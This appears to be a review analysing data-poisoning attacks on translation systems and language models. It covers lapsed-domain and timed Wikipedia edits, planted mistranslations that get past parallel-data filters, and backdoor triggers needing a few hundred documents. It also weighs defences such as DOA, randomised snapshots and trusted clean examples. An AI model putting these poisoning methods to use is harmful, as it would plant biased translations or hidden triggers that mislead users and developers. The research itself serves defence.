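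*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* discusses a similar weakness in Common Crawl in an appendix. If somebody buys a lapsed domain that was in earlier crawls, the crawler may return and save whatever is there now. Other websites may still link to the domain, so it would probably have a higher harmonic centrality than a new one. No moderator reviews the page, and the new owner doesn't need to know exactly when the crawler will visit, as long as they keep the domain. Hashes don't prevent this, because every crawl is supposed to collect new content.

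The researchers did not try this attack. They observed that domains which fail to respond in several consecutive crawls seem to drop in priority, so the advantage of an old domain may fade. Of the domains they bought, a single one accounted for more than 90 per cent of the recorded responses. This is weak evidence of how a working site would fare, because the researchers had set their servers to return errors.

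Text that makes up a tiny share of the archive can make up a much larger share of a corpus that developers select from it. The researchers calculate that one megabyte would be about 2.5 billionths of a Common Crawl release. If the same megabyte passed the selection for CC-100, a collection of monolingual text in many languages, it would make up 0.0012 per cent of the English part and 9.1 per cent of the part in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia. The CC-100 shares are upper limits, because they assume that the filters keep everything. The size of the whole archive therefore gives little protection to a language with few pages in it.

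For crawls of this kind, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* can suggest only that developers trust content when it appears on many different websites, and it leaves the details to future work. This rule would suit famous images and widely repeated facts better than translations, since most translated sentences appear on only one website.

### Timed edits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia is easy to edit, but its volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes. Developers normally train on downloaded snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which the Wikimedia Foundation publishes on a regular schedule, rather than on the live site. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker uses that schedule to make a malicious edit just before a snapshot is taken, leaving volunteers little time to remove it.

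When *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* examined Wikipedia, Wikimedia started a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. The program took nearly a day to work through the articles, in a fixed order and at a steady speed. The researchers could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about 30 minutes, though the true time was itself uncertain by a similar amount. They also found that about 32 per cent of reversions in 18 months of edit records came more than an hour after the edit.

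They then estimated the share of articles that an attacker could have poisoned with one edit each:

A = (1/N) Σ bᵢ × (1 − rᵢ),

where N is the number of articles, bᵢ is 1 if the edit to article i comes before its snapshot and 0 if it comes too late, and rᵢ is the chance that a volunteer reverts it before the snapshot. An early edit is more likely to be reverted and a late one may miss the snapshot, so the researchers looked for the best compromise. The result was 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia.

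The calculation was deliberately cautious. Where the researchers did not know the exact time of a snapshot, they assumed the time least favourable to the attacker, both for missing the snapshot and for being reverted. They also allowed only one attempt per article. However, they acknowledge that nobody could edit millions of articles without running into Wikipedia's editing limits and bans, so the 6.5 per cent is more useful as the average chance that one well-timed edit would succeed. It is an estimate from records, since the researchers made no edits themselves.

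It also describes edits that somebody noticed and reverted. An attacker who wants a mistranslation may need to change only one word, and a plausible wrong word could stay on the page for months, so the attacker wouldn't need to time the edit carefully.

Many other Wikipedia editions appeared easier to poison than the English one. The estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2, and 22 were higher than the estimate for English. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the time of each article's snapshot easier to predict. Wikipedia also tends to make up more of the training data in languages other than English. The researchers could not obtain the snapshots they needed for German, the source language in most of the translation attacks described above.

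They proposed two defences. The first is for Wikimedia to copy articles in random order, so that an attacker wouldn't know when to edit. If a snapshot takes 24 hours and vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to detect, this would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or nearly 90 per cent, of articles from a single false edit. It would work less well if the attacker used other accounts to put the edit back. The second is for Wikimedia to hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Of the edits that volunteers eventually revert on English Wikipedia, they catch about half within five minutes and about 90 per cent within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism in a snapshot by a factor of five. Wikimedia acknowledged the problem before the paper came out, but the paper doesn't report that Wikimedia adopted either defence.

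These estimates apply fairly directly to back-translation and language models if the developer uses Wikipedia snapshots, because an attacker needs to edit only one language. Parallel data is harder to poison this way. Developers do mine sentence pairs from Wikipedia, as in the WikiMatrix collection, but articles on the same subject in two languages are often written separately, so the attacker would need a matching sentence in both editions when each snapshot is taken. If the chances were 6.5 per cent in English and 8.2 per cent in the other language, and independent, both edits would be in the snapshots only about 0.5 per cent of the time. An attacker could improve on that by adding a false translation of a sentence that already exists in the other edition, which takes only one edit.

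## Does planted text survive alignment and filtering?

After a crawler saves a bilingual page, the planted sentence pairs reach the training data only if the parallel data miner extracts them. Of the four translation studies, only Xu and colleagues tested this with web pages. They added false sentence pairs to real news pages and counted how many Bitextor extracted as training data.

### Poisoned news pages in Bitextor

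The researchers downloaded 48 pairs of German and English pages about refugees, all published in 2020, from the UN Refugee Agency's website. They prepared 144 poison instances with the "stop refugees" mistranslation. For each, they took a correct sentence pair from an existing corpus and changed only the English translation of the trigger.

They divided the instances by length into three groups of 48 and tested one group at a time, adding one instance at a random place in the article in each pair of pages. As a control, they put clean instances into the same pages. Bitextor matched the pages using a bilingual dictionary and paired the sentences using Hunalign. The filter Bicleaner then scored the sentence pairs, and they discarded those below 0.7, which they describe as a strict threshold.

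| Length of the English sentence | Poison instances kept | Clean instances kept | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 to 10 words | 40.3% | 47.9% | 7.6 |
| 20 to 30 words | 47.9% | 55.5% | 7.6 |
| 50 to 97 words | 17.3% | 23.6% | 6.3 |
| Average | 35.2% | 42.3% | 7.1 |

Xu and colleagues write that poison instances were "only 7.1%" less likely to be extracted than clean ones, but this is the difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the miner was about 17 per cent less likely to extract a poison instance.

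The miner also lost 57.7 per cent of the correct translations, so the wrong word did not cause most of its rejections. The wrong word may have made no difference at all. If each average came from 144 independent trials, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) would be about 6 points, nearly as large as the difference. But the difference has the same direction in all three groups, so a small real effect is plausible.

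If these rates held elsewhere, about a third of the poison on crawled pages would reach the training data, but the experiment is too narrow to show that they would. All the pages came from one website with well-matched German and English versions, whereas an attacker with a new site would have to supply the matching pages as well. The researchers tested only one mistranslation, in one language pair, with one false sentence pair per page. They also assumed that a crawler had already saved the pages.

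### Why one wrong word gets through

A filter designed to catch mismatched pairs can give each pair a single score for how well the two sentences match as a whole. Many filters do this with an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, even in different languages. Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, write the score for a source sentence x and a translation y as

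a(x, y) = cos(e(x), e(y)),

where e(x) and e(y) are the two lists and cos is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The filter keeps the pair if a(x, y) is at least τ, a threshold that the developer chooses for each language pair.

Suppose a 25-word German sentence describes an EU programme to help refugees in Turkey. An English version with "stop" in place of "help" still has the right subject, place names, numbers and grammar, so its embedding will probably be close to that of the correct translation. Raising the threshold is a poor remedy because honest translators paraphrase and leave things out. A free but correct translation may well score lower than a literal one with a single false word, as the harmless variant did under BLEU.

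Ibrahim and colleagues therefore treat this score as a test of whether two sentences have roughly the same content. They judge the translation's accuracy and fluency with different tools, since a well-matched pair can still contain mistranslations.

In Xu and colleagues' figures, the miner kept 27 per cent fewer poison instances than clean ones among the longest sentences, 16 per cent fewer among the shortest and 14 per cent fewer among the medium ones. This doesn't support their view that long sentences would hide the change best, but the groups are too small to settle the question.

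Xu and colleagues suggest that developers build detectors sensitive enough to notice a mismatch between single words. A simpler precaution would be to search for insulting or unusual words beside the names of likely targets, such as celebrities. A word list could find "reprobate" next to "Albert Einstein", but it would help little against "stop refugees", because both words are common and honest writers also use them together. Xu and colleagues did not compare how well existing filters detect their poison, and left that to later research.

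### When the poison looks better than the real data

Wang and colleagues (2024) tested two common filters on Malay and Javanese, a language pair with less data than German and English, much of it poor. They created 1,024 poisoned instances with each of three methods and counted how many remained after each filter removed the lowest-scoring 20 per cent of the data.

One filter used fastText, a program that recognises 176 languages, to estimate how likely each sentence was to be in its labelled language. The other used LASER, an embedding model that developers often use to find translated sentences in web text.

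| How the researchers made the poison | Left after language identification | Left after LASER |
|---|---:|---:|
| Put the trigger and toxin into randomly chosen sentence pairs | 76.07% | 90.71% |
| Replaced the correct translation of the trigger with the toxin | 99.85% | 97.09% |
| Put poisoned Indonesian–English pairs among the Malay–Javanese ones | 50.71% | 99.99% |

Each filter removed a fifth of the whole dataset, so about 80 per cent of the clean data remained. In four of the six tests, more than 80 per cent of the poison remained, which means the filter removed poison less often than clean text. Language identification removed so little of the poison made by replacing words that the poison's share of the remaining data rose by about a quarter.

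Wang and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the ordinary Malay–Javanese data, which includes fragments of software menus. They made the word-replacement poison from simple, well-formed sentences written by a language model, and a filter that scores sentence pairs by quality will rank such text above much of the real data. More surprisingly, inserting a trigger and toxin at random raised the LASER scores of Malay–Javanese pairs, although the result was often ungrammatical.

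LASER kept nearly all of the Indonesian–English pairs because it is designed to compare meanings regardless of language, and the pairs were correct translations except for the toxin. A developer who used both filters would presumably remove at least the half that language identification caught, but the study reports results for each filter separately.

Removing a fifth of the data is mild by ParaCrawl's standards, but a stricter threshold helps only if poisoned text tends to score lower than clean text. Wang and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and found that neither filter separated poisoned from clean text well for Malay and Javanese, except when language identification was used on the wrong-language pairs. They seldom saw this problem for Indonesian and English, where the unpoisoned data was of better quality.

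### A defence that searches for the odd word

An attacker usually has to repeat the same mistranslation many times, and a developer can search for that repetition. *Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2022) proposed a filter that uses this repetition, called DOA (Detect Outlier Alignment). It searches for English words that have no proper counterpart in the source sentence and make the English less natural.

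DOA begins with a word-alignment program that learns from the training data which words tend to translate each other. This produces a list of matching fragments, such as the German word for "immigrant" and its usual English translation. If the data is poisoned, the list will also pair that German word with "illegal immigrant".

The method then checks every fragment that occurs more than ten times. It takes a sample of N sentence pairs containing the fragment and edits the English sentences, either by deleting some or all of the fragment's English words or by substituting the most common alternative translation. A language model, GPT-2, scores each sentence before and after the edit. Let ℓ(T) measure how unlikely the model finds an English sentence T, and let T′ be the edited version. The score for an edit is

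s = (1/N) Σ 1[ℓ(Tⱼ) − ℓ(Tⱼ′) ≥ ε],

where 1[…] counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. This is the share of sampled sentences that the edit improves by at least ε. If a deletion improves more than 90 per cent of them, or a substitution more than 80 per cent, DOA removes every sentence pair that contains the fragment. The researchers say they chose these limits by intuition.

They tested DOA on German-to-English and Czech-to-English systems. For each kind of attack they tried several triggers and toxins, filtered the poisoned data and trained a new system on what remained. The German results were:

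| Attack | Poison removed | Share of removed pairs that were poison | Attack success without DOA | Attack success with DOA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One word inserted ("illegal immigrants") | 78.1% | 37.0% | 89.1% | 20.0% |
| A phrase inserted | 49.2% | 23.3% | 83.0% | 41.3% |
| A word replaced ("stop" for "help") | 11.5% | 5.5% | 57.9% | 40.5% |
| One word inserted in English text for back-translation | 69.5% | 24.4% | 34.1% | 5.2% |
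| The same, where the reverse model omits the word | 78.0% | 24.6% | 63.8% | 10.7% |

The results behind these averages vary widely between triggers. DOA deletes every pair that contains a fragment it flags, so an attack tends either to fail or to survive almost intact. In the German attacks that inserted a phrase, DOA missed the poison about vaccines and immigrants but reduced the success rate to around zero for the other triggers. In the Czech attacks of the same kind, it removed only 2 per cent of the poison, and the success rate fell only from 78.3 to 76.3 per cent.

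DOA was weakest against replaced words, the kind of poison that Xu and colleagues had put through Bitextor. Wang and colleagues (2022) explain that a replacement greatly changes a sentence's meaning but barely affects its quality. A language model given only the English has little basis for flagging "stop refugees". Some of the replacements in the test were clumsy, such as "Albert Elizabeth" for "Albert Einstein", and more natural ones would probably be harder to detect.

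Detection rates were highest for attacks triggered by a meaningless string such as "cf". In German, DOA removed 99.7 per cent of the poison with a long toxin, and the attack's success rate fell from 89.0 per cent to zero. These results have little bearing on planted web text, because ordinary users don't type such strings. The Czech results for these attacks are also doubtful. According to the published tables, DOA removed all the poison with a long toxin, yet the attack still succeeded 36.8 per cent of the time. With a short toxin, it removed only 60 per cent of the poison, yet the success rate was zero. The researchers may have accidentally swapped the two success rates.

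Even in the best German result for a real word or name, nearly two-thirds of the sentence pairs that DOA deleted were harmless. The tests with replaced words produced about 300 such false alarms. The deletions did not visibly reduce translation quality, since BLEU stayed within 0.3 points of its previous value in every German test. But a developer couldn't treat a flagged phrase as proof of an attack and would have to check many harmless phrases to find a malicious one. The tests used a small training set and don't show how many false alarms DOA would produce in a web-sized corpus.

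The method depends on a good language model for the target language and on reliable word alignments. Both tests used translation into English, for which good language models are easy to find. Wang and colleagues concede that low-resource languages may lack such models and have worse alignments. In their own tests, some failures came from alignment errors that led DOA to try deleting essential words. Scoring so many sentences with a language model is also slow. An attacker could in theory poison the language model too, though the researchers consider success at both very unlikely.

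### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Newer filters rely more on neural networks. Oepen and colleagues used one, Bicleaner AI, as the last step in extracting the sentence pairs of HPLT 3.0. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), which describes the previous release, reports a multilingual version of Bicleaner AI that can also score language pairs it wasn't trained on. Bicleaner AI may notice wrong words that the older Bicleaner missed, but we can't tell from Xu and colleagues' experiment whether it does.

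The HPLT pipeline also cleans and deduplicates web documents before Bitextor searches them for translations. Whether a planted sentence pair survives therefore depends partly on the quality of the pages around it, as it did for the comments that Graf and colleagues studied.

The speakers who checked samples of HPLT 3.0 read an average of 348 documents per language, so they were unlikely to find a targeted attack. If one document in 10,000 were poisoned, a random sample of 348 would include a poisoned one about 3 per cent of the time. The readers were looking for pornography, leftover page elements, unnatural text and the wrong language. They also read each document without its translation, so they would not have noticed a fluent mistranslation.

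Some developers leave the final filtering to the users of their datasets. *DocHPLT* (2025) describes a collection of whole translated documents that includes even sentences with no matching translation. The collection comes with Bicleaner scores, which users can filter by as they choose, so two systems trained on it can have quite different protection against planted text.

Quality-estimation models should be better at finding a wrong word. They compare a translation with the source sentence, without a reference translation, and should give a lower score if part of the meaning is wrong. *Just Go Parallel* used one of these models, CometKiwi-2022, to filter sentence pairs for training language models.

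Other developers use a general-purpose language model as the judge. *MERIT* (2026) combines such a model's scores with simple statistics on length, punctuation and digits to filter data for low-resource languages paired with Chinese. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) kept only translations that received full marks on every criterion from a judge with 70 billion parameters. It filtered machine translations, but a developer could apply the same rule to pairs mined from the web. A strict judge that reads both sentences seems the most likely of these filters to detect that "help" has become "stop", but running it on a billion sentence pairs would be expensive.

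We have little evidence of how well any of these tools would reject poison. Ibrahim and colleagues compared nine of them, including Bicleaner AI, quality-estimation models and language-model judges, on professional translations in 41,412 translation directions. A reliable tool should give these translations scores close to 1. MetricX, a quality-estimation model, had the best average, 0.62, and Bicleaner AI averaged 0.21. These averages include many languages that the tools were not designed to handle. Qwen3-4B, a small language model used as a judge, averaged 0.62 overall but 0.85 where it officially supported both languages.

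In 18.3 per cent of translation directions, even the best tool gave professional translations an average score below 0.5. A developer working on those languages can't set a strict threshold without throwing away much of the good data. Ibrahim and colleagues advise caution with automatic filtering for these languages.

The test contained only good translations, so it couldn't show whether the tools reject bad ones, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested embedding models by asking them to pick out the correct translation of a sentence from all the sentences in a benchmark. They scored the results by mean reciprocal rank,

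MRR = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ,

where N is the number of sentences and rᵢ is the position of the correct translation in the model's ranking for sentence i. The best model averaged 0.963 out of a possible 1. However, its task was to tell the correct translation from other sentences in the benchmark. Telling it from a copy with one word changed would be much harder, and the benchmark did not include that test.

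A search of papers published since June 2024 found no test of current parallel-data filters against deliberate poison. Researchers could run such a test fairly easily, without publishing anything on the web, by scoring the poison instances from the earlier studies with the newer filters.

Developers working on the smallest languages sometimes have only simple rules for filtering sentence pairs. *Mobilizing the Archive* (2026), which extracts pairs from archival documents, discards a pair if one sentence is more than twice as long as the other, if both are very short, or if the two are almost identical. It also checks that the sentence meant to be in the larger language is in that language and that the other sentence is not. None of these rules compares the sentences' meanings, so if applied to web text, they would not catch a fluent pair with one word changed.

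Developers can avoid the problem by using less web text. *Climbing the Ladder* (2026) describes a Sicilian–English training set of 27,386 pairs, 15,848 of them from a mined collection that one of the researchers rescored and filtered. For later training, the researchers replaced the web text with sources they selected, including grammar exercises and issues of the periodical *Arba Sicula*. An outsider with a website can't easily poison such a collection, but few languages have enough selected text to train a good system without the web.

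## How many poisoned sentence pairs are enough?

About a third of the false sentence pairs ended up in the training data in the one trial that put poisoned pages through Bitextor. Whether these pairs change a translation depends on their number and on how many correct translations of the same phrase the data also contains. Xu and colleagues measured both effects by training German-to-English systems on data with known numbers of poison instances.

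### A phrase with no correct examples

The small training set held about 197,000 sentence pairs from transcripts of talks. Before adding any poison, Xu and colleagues removed every pair that contained the trigger phrase, so the system could learn the phrase only from the attacker's examples. A real system would face the same situation if the trigger were a newly coined term.

For "help refugees", 16 poison instances, or 0.008 per cent of the training set, raised the success rate above 60 per cent. "Immigrant" required slightly more instances, and its success rate climbed most steeply between 16 and 32. Xu and colleagues reported a success rate of 65 per cent or more with 32 instances. After that, each doubling added less, and the rate approached 100 per cent with thousands of instances. Wallace and colleagues found a similar result with their plain "iced coffee" instances.

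These numbers are low partly because Xu and colleagues trained the system for 30 passes over the whole training set, so 16 poison instances amounted to 480 exposures. Developers of large language models often use each document only once.

The attack worked on a range of phrases. Xu and colleagues targeted the names of five organisations and five famous people, using 32 poison instances for each target. They added a fake web address after names such as "Stanford University" and the word "fraud" before names such as "Albert Einstein", and describe the attacks as generally effective in all ten cases. They also attached ten different adjectives to "immigrants", and flattering ones worked as well as insulting ones. Adjectives that were rare in the training data tended to work better, with a correlation of −0.47 between frequency and success, but with only ten words, chance alone would produce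 a correlation that strong about one time in six.

Of the three designs tested, the better translation systems were easier to poison. The Transformer had the highest BLEU (29.6) and the highest attack success rate at every number of poison instances, while an older recurrent network had the lowest BLEU (25.2) and the lowest success rate. The Transformer also had the fewest parameters, so size doesn't explain the result. Xu and colleagues suggest that systems that are better at learning correct translations are also better at learning false ones.

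Poisoning even improved BLEU on sentences about immigrants, because a poisoned pair is a good translation apart from one word, and the system learns useful vocabulary from it. A developer who judged a web source by whether it improved translations on its own subject might keep the poisoned source.

### Collisions with correct translations

Most phrases an attacker would care about already have correct translations in the training data. To study how these collide with the poison, Xu and colleagues added 16, 128 or 1,024 clean instances to the small training set along with the poison.

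Sixteen clean instances of "immigrant" roughly doubled the number of poison instances needed for a success rate of 80 per cent. For "help refugees", the success rate rose most steeply between 512 and 1,024 poison instances when the data held 1,024 clean ones. Without clean instances, it rose sharply somewhere between 2 and 16 poison instances.

A simple guess is that the system copies the frequencies in its training data. With p poison instances and c clean ones, it would then produce the false translation with probability

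P(false translation) = p / (p + c).

The formula is about right at the extremes. The attack failed when clean instances far outnumbered poison ones, and nearly always worked when poison ones far outnumbered clean ones. But the formula predicts a success rate of one half whenever the two numbers are equal, while Xu and colleagues found that the rate rose as both increased together from 16 to 128 to 1,024. They conclude that the absolute numbers affect success more than the ratio does.

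They don't explain why, but another of their experiments suggests a possible reason. A system fine-tuned on data with four or fewer clean instances of "immigrant" could not produce the word at all, with or without "illegal" in front. Sixteen examples of each translation may likewise be too few for a system to learn the German words reliably, and the success rate counts any other mistake as a failed attack.

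True examples may have an advantage over poisoned ones because they agree with the rest of the data, but the evidence is mixed. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested a similar idea with language models trained on contradictory answers to the same questions. Such models often prefer the correct answer, but in the study's main tests they showed no preference for it when the false answers all followed one consistent rule. They did prefer the correct answer over a different kind of single-rule error. An attacker's mistranslation is also consistent, since it changes the same phrase to the same wrong phrase every time. If the main result for single-rule false answers carries over to translation, clean instances would protect a phrase only through their number.

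### Thirty million sentence pairs

Xu and colleagues then attacked a much larger system, the German-to-English winner of a 2019 research competition. They retrained it on 29.6 million sentence pairs, including 6,356 clean instances of "immigrant", and added between 512 and 8,192 poison instances. The table below gives their success rates and BLEU scores, along with two columns of shares calculated from their counts.

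| Poison instances | Share of all training pairs | Share of pairs containing the trigger | Attack success rate | BLEU |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | – | 40.7 |
| 512 | 0.0017% | 7.5% | 0.9% | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.0035% | 13.9% | 15.6% | 40.7 |
| 2,048 | 0.0069% | 24.4% | 53.0% | 40.8 |
| 4,096 | 0.014% | 39.2% | 87.3% | 40.8 |
| 8,192 | 0.028% | 56.3% | 96.4% | 40.6 |

The paper is inconsistent about these results. Its abstract gives a success rate of over 50 per cent for a poisoning budget of 0.006 per cent, which matches the row for 2,048 instances if the budget is truncated rather than rounded. The introduction gives the budget as 0.1 per cent, which would be nearly 30,000 sentence pairs, more than three times the largest number tested. The text also gives a success rate above 90 per cent for 4,096 instances, but the table gives 87.3. The counts in the table are the safest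 figures to use.

With 2,048 poison instances, clean instances still outnumbered the poison, but the system wrote "illegal immigrant" more than half the time. A system that copied the frequencies in its training data would have done so about a quarter of the time. The design of the experiment may have contributed to this result. The poison instances and the test sentences came from the same pool of sentence pairs. To reuse the earlier test, Xu and colleagues removed the 3,512 of the 9,868 clean training instances that also belonged to this pool. The remaining clean instances may therefore have resembled the test sentences less than the poison did.

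A real attacker would also have faced all 9,868. If the number of poison instances needed grows in proportion to that figure, a 53 per cent success rate would have required about 3,200 instead of 2,048.

The table covers only one word with one added adjective, "illegal immigrant". This common English phrase would have appeared in the system's unpoisoned training text, which may make it easier to plant than an unusual combination. Xu and colleagues did not repeat the large experiment with "help refugees" or any of the names.

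### Pre-training and fine-tuning

The same number of poison instances can be harmless or very effective, depending on the stage of training in which they appear. Xu and colleagues first poisoned only the pre-training data, using between 2 and 8,192 instances of "illegal immigrant". They then fine-tuned each system on news commentary containing between 2 and 1,024 clean instances and no poisoned ones. After fine-tuning, the attack's average success rate was at most 3 per cent, and almost zero for most numbers of clean instances.

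The 3 per cent came with 8 clean instances. With fewer, the systems could no longer translate "immigrant" at all, so they couldn't produce "illegal immigrant" either. With 16 or more, the correct translation displaced the malicious one.

This is encouraging for developers, but the result is weaker than it looks. Each figure is an average over 13 levels of poisoning, so an average of 3 per cent could include a success rate as high as 39 per cent at one level. The fine-tuning data was also nearly twice as large as the pre-training data (361,000 sentence pairs against 197,000). Developers who adapt a large system to a particular use often have far less data for fine-tuning than for pre-training, and a short round of fine-tuning would presumably remove less of the poisoning's effect. Xu and colleagues did not test whether clean fine-tuning would repair the system they had poisoned with 30 million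 sentence pairs.

Poison in the fine-tuning data was much more effective. Xu and colleagues took the published, unpoisoned version of the 2019 competition winner and fine-tuned it on the 197,000 pairs of talk transcripts. With 32 poison instances among them, the success rate was nearly 80 per cent. The system's earlier training on tens of millions of sentence pairs gave it little protection.

In a smaller test, systems were pre-trained with 128, 1,024 or 8,192 clean instances and then fine-tuned on poisoned data. The attack succeeded more often than when the same clean and poison instances appeared together in a single round of training. Fine-tuning seems to weaken both correct and false translations learned in pre-training, so the fine-tuning data largely determines how the system translates the phrase.

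An outsider with a website benefits from this only if the developer fine-tunes on web pages. Developers are more likely to use text mined in bulk in the first stage of training, and later training on clean data can weaken its effect.

### Trusted examples as a defence

Developers can also use collisions as a defence, by adding verified clean instances of sensitive terms, such as the names of public figures or minorities, before any attack. In the large experiment, the attack succeeded 0.9 per cent of the time with about 12 clean instances for every poison one, and 15.6 per cent of the time with about 6. Developers don't know how many poison instances there are, so it is sensible to add many more clean instances of a term than the number of poison instances that the untrusted part of the corpus could plausibly hold.

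Xu and colleagues concede that preparing and checking so many examples would be expensive. The method also protects only the terms the developer thinks of, and an attacker can target any name or phrase in the language, including new ones.

A variant that takes less work is to concentrate on the fine-tuning data, which is usually small enough to check. Xu and colleagues advise people who fine-tune someone else's system either to use one from a supplier they fully trust or to include enough clean instances of every sensitive phrase in their own data. They suggest paying particular attention to terms that are present but rare in that data, because in their results 8 clean instances were enough to revive the word but too few to remove the insult.

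The added examples have to contain the trigger, because other clean data may not dilute the poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that such data can even strengthen an attack on a language model. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and got an obsolete one from an 1838 book. Afterwards, at most 10 per cent of the models' answers to Michael on other subjects read as if written in the 19th century. When they added 20,000 examples in which users called James or Alice got modern bird names, the share rose to between 72 and 77 per cent for Michael but stayed low for other users.

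Their explanation is that the 600 examples alone don't show whether the old-fashioned answers go with Michael or with birds. The added examples rule out birds, so the model attaches the behaviour to the name. Translation data already provides this contrast, since nearly every sentence pair lacks the trigger and has a correct translation. Adding ten million more such pairs would therefore not necessarily weaken the poison. Clarke and colleagues still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100 instead of 600, and the same amount of training, the share for one of the models was only 7.7 per cent.

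### 250 documents in a language model

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, argued that the success of a poisoning attack on a language model depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, the measure researchers usually used until recently. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, so larger models got proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

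Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a made-up marker and several hundred random tokens. The attacker's aim was a model that writes nonsense whenever it sees the marker. To measure this, Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the marker. Perplexity is a measure of how unpredictable a text is,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ ln P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) ),

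where T is the number of tokens and P is the probability that a model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. The researchers counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. If the poisoned share of the training text had determined success, the largest model would have needed more than 20 times as many documents as the smallest.

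They found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often, regardless of the share. In a further test, it made little difference whether the model had seen a quarter, a half or nearly all of its clean training text before the poisoning began.

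Fine-tuning gave the clearest comparison. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 questions and answers, some of which contained the trigger and a German answer. In all three cases, the success rate passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They fitted the results with the formula

S = (2/N)^(0.9^p),

where S is the success rate, N the number of training examples and p the number of poisoned ones. Solving for p gives

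p = ln[ ln(N/2) / ln(1/S) ] / ln(1/0.9).

The formula includes the size of the dataset, N, only as the logarithm of a logarithm. For a success rate of 80 per cent, it gives 32 poisoned examples when N is 1,000 and 37 when N is 100,000. The experiment needed more in both cases, perhaps because the paper rounds its constants, so the formula is a better guide to the trend than to the exact numbers. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data. The learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) mattered much more than the size of the dataset. When they reduced it to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90.

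In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) planted similar triggers in a more realistic training run. They trained English and French models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, up to several hundred times as much text as Souly and colleagues used. One sequence of three Latin words was meant to switch the model from English to French, and another from English to German. Each trigger appeared in 25,600 documents, and the models were trained on each document once.

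| Model | Switched to French | Switched to German |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion parameters | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The trigger still worked despite the trillions of clean tokens in the training data. But Godey and colleagues used 25,600 poisoned documents, about 100 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, and tried no smaller number. Their result is therefore consistent with the idea that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the training data grows, but it doesn't test that idea.

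### Number or share?

These findings seem to conflict with the translation results. If a fixed number of examples were always enough, the 32 poison instances that worked on "immigrant" in the small training set should also have worked in the large one, where even 512 had almost no effect.

A difference between the triggers could explain this. Almost nobody writes a made-up marker or a particular string of invented Latin, so the clean data contains no examples of how a text should continue after it, and adding more clean text does nothing to counteract the poison. "Immigrant," however, is an ordinary word, so a larger corpus contains more correct translations of it. The number of these translations grew even faster than the corpus between Xu and colleagues' small and large training sets.

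Suppose that a fraction f of the N training pairs contains the trigger and translates it correctly, so that there are fN clean instances. Suppose also that an attacker needs k poison instances for each clean one, and never fewer than some minimum m. The number needed is then roughly

p ≈ max(m, k × f × N).

For a made-up trigger, f is zero and the attacker needs m poisoned pairs however large the corpus is, which is what Souly and colleagues observed. For an ordinary word, f stays roughly the same as the corpus grows, so the number needed rises with N and remains a constant share of the corpus, k × f. Both descriptions of poisoning could therefore be right, but for different kinds of trigger.

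A rough comparison of Xu and colleagues' results suggests that an attack needs more poison instances when there are more clean ones: it needed tens against none, hundreds against 1,024 and thousands against 6,356. The poison's share of the training data doesn't explain the results. In the small training set, with 1,024 clean instances of "help refugees", the attack's success rose sharply between 512 and 1,024 poison instances, or 0.26 to 0.52 per cent of the data. At that share, an attack on the large training set would have needed at least 77,000 poison instances, but it reached 53 per cent success with 2,048. Nor is the number needed fixed, since "immigrant" took at most a few dozen in one training set and about two thousand in the other.

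But k varies. In the small training set, the attacker needed more than one extra poison instance for each of the first 16 clean instances. In the large one, 4,096 poison instances reached 87.3 per cent against 6,356 clean ones, or about two-thirds of a poison instance for each clean one. The comparison also mixes two phrases and two sizes of system, so the formula explains the direction of the results better than the exact numbers.

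Other research on language models also suggests that common material is harder to overwrite. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that models are more likely to recall a fact correctly the more often it occurs in the training text. The study did not try to replace those facts with false ones, so it is only indirect evidence about poisoning.

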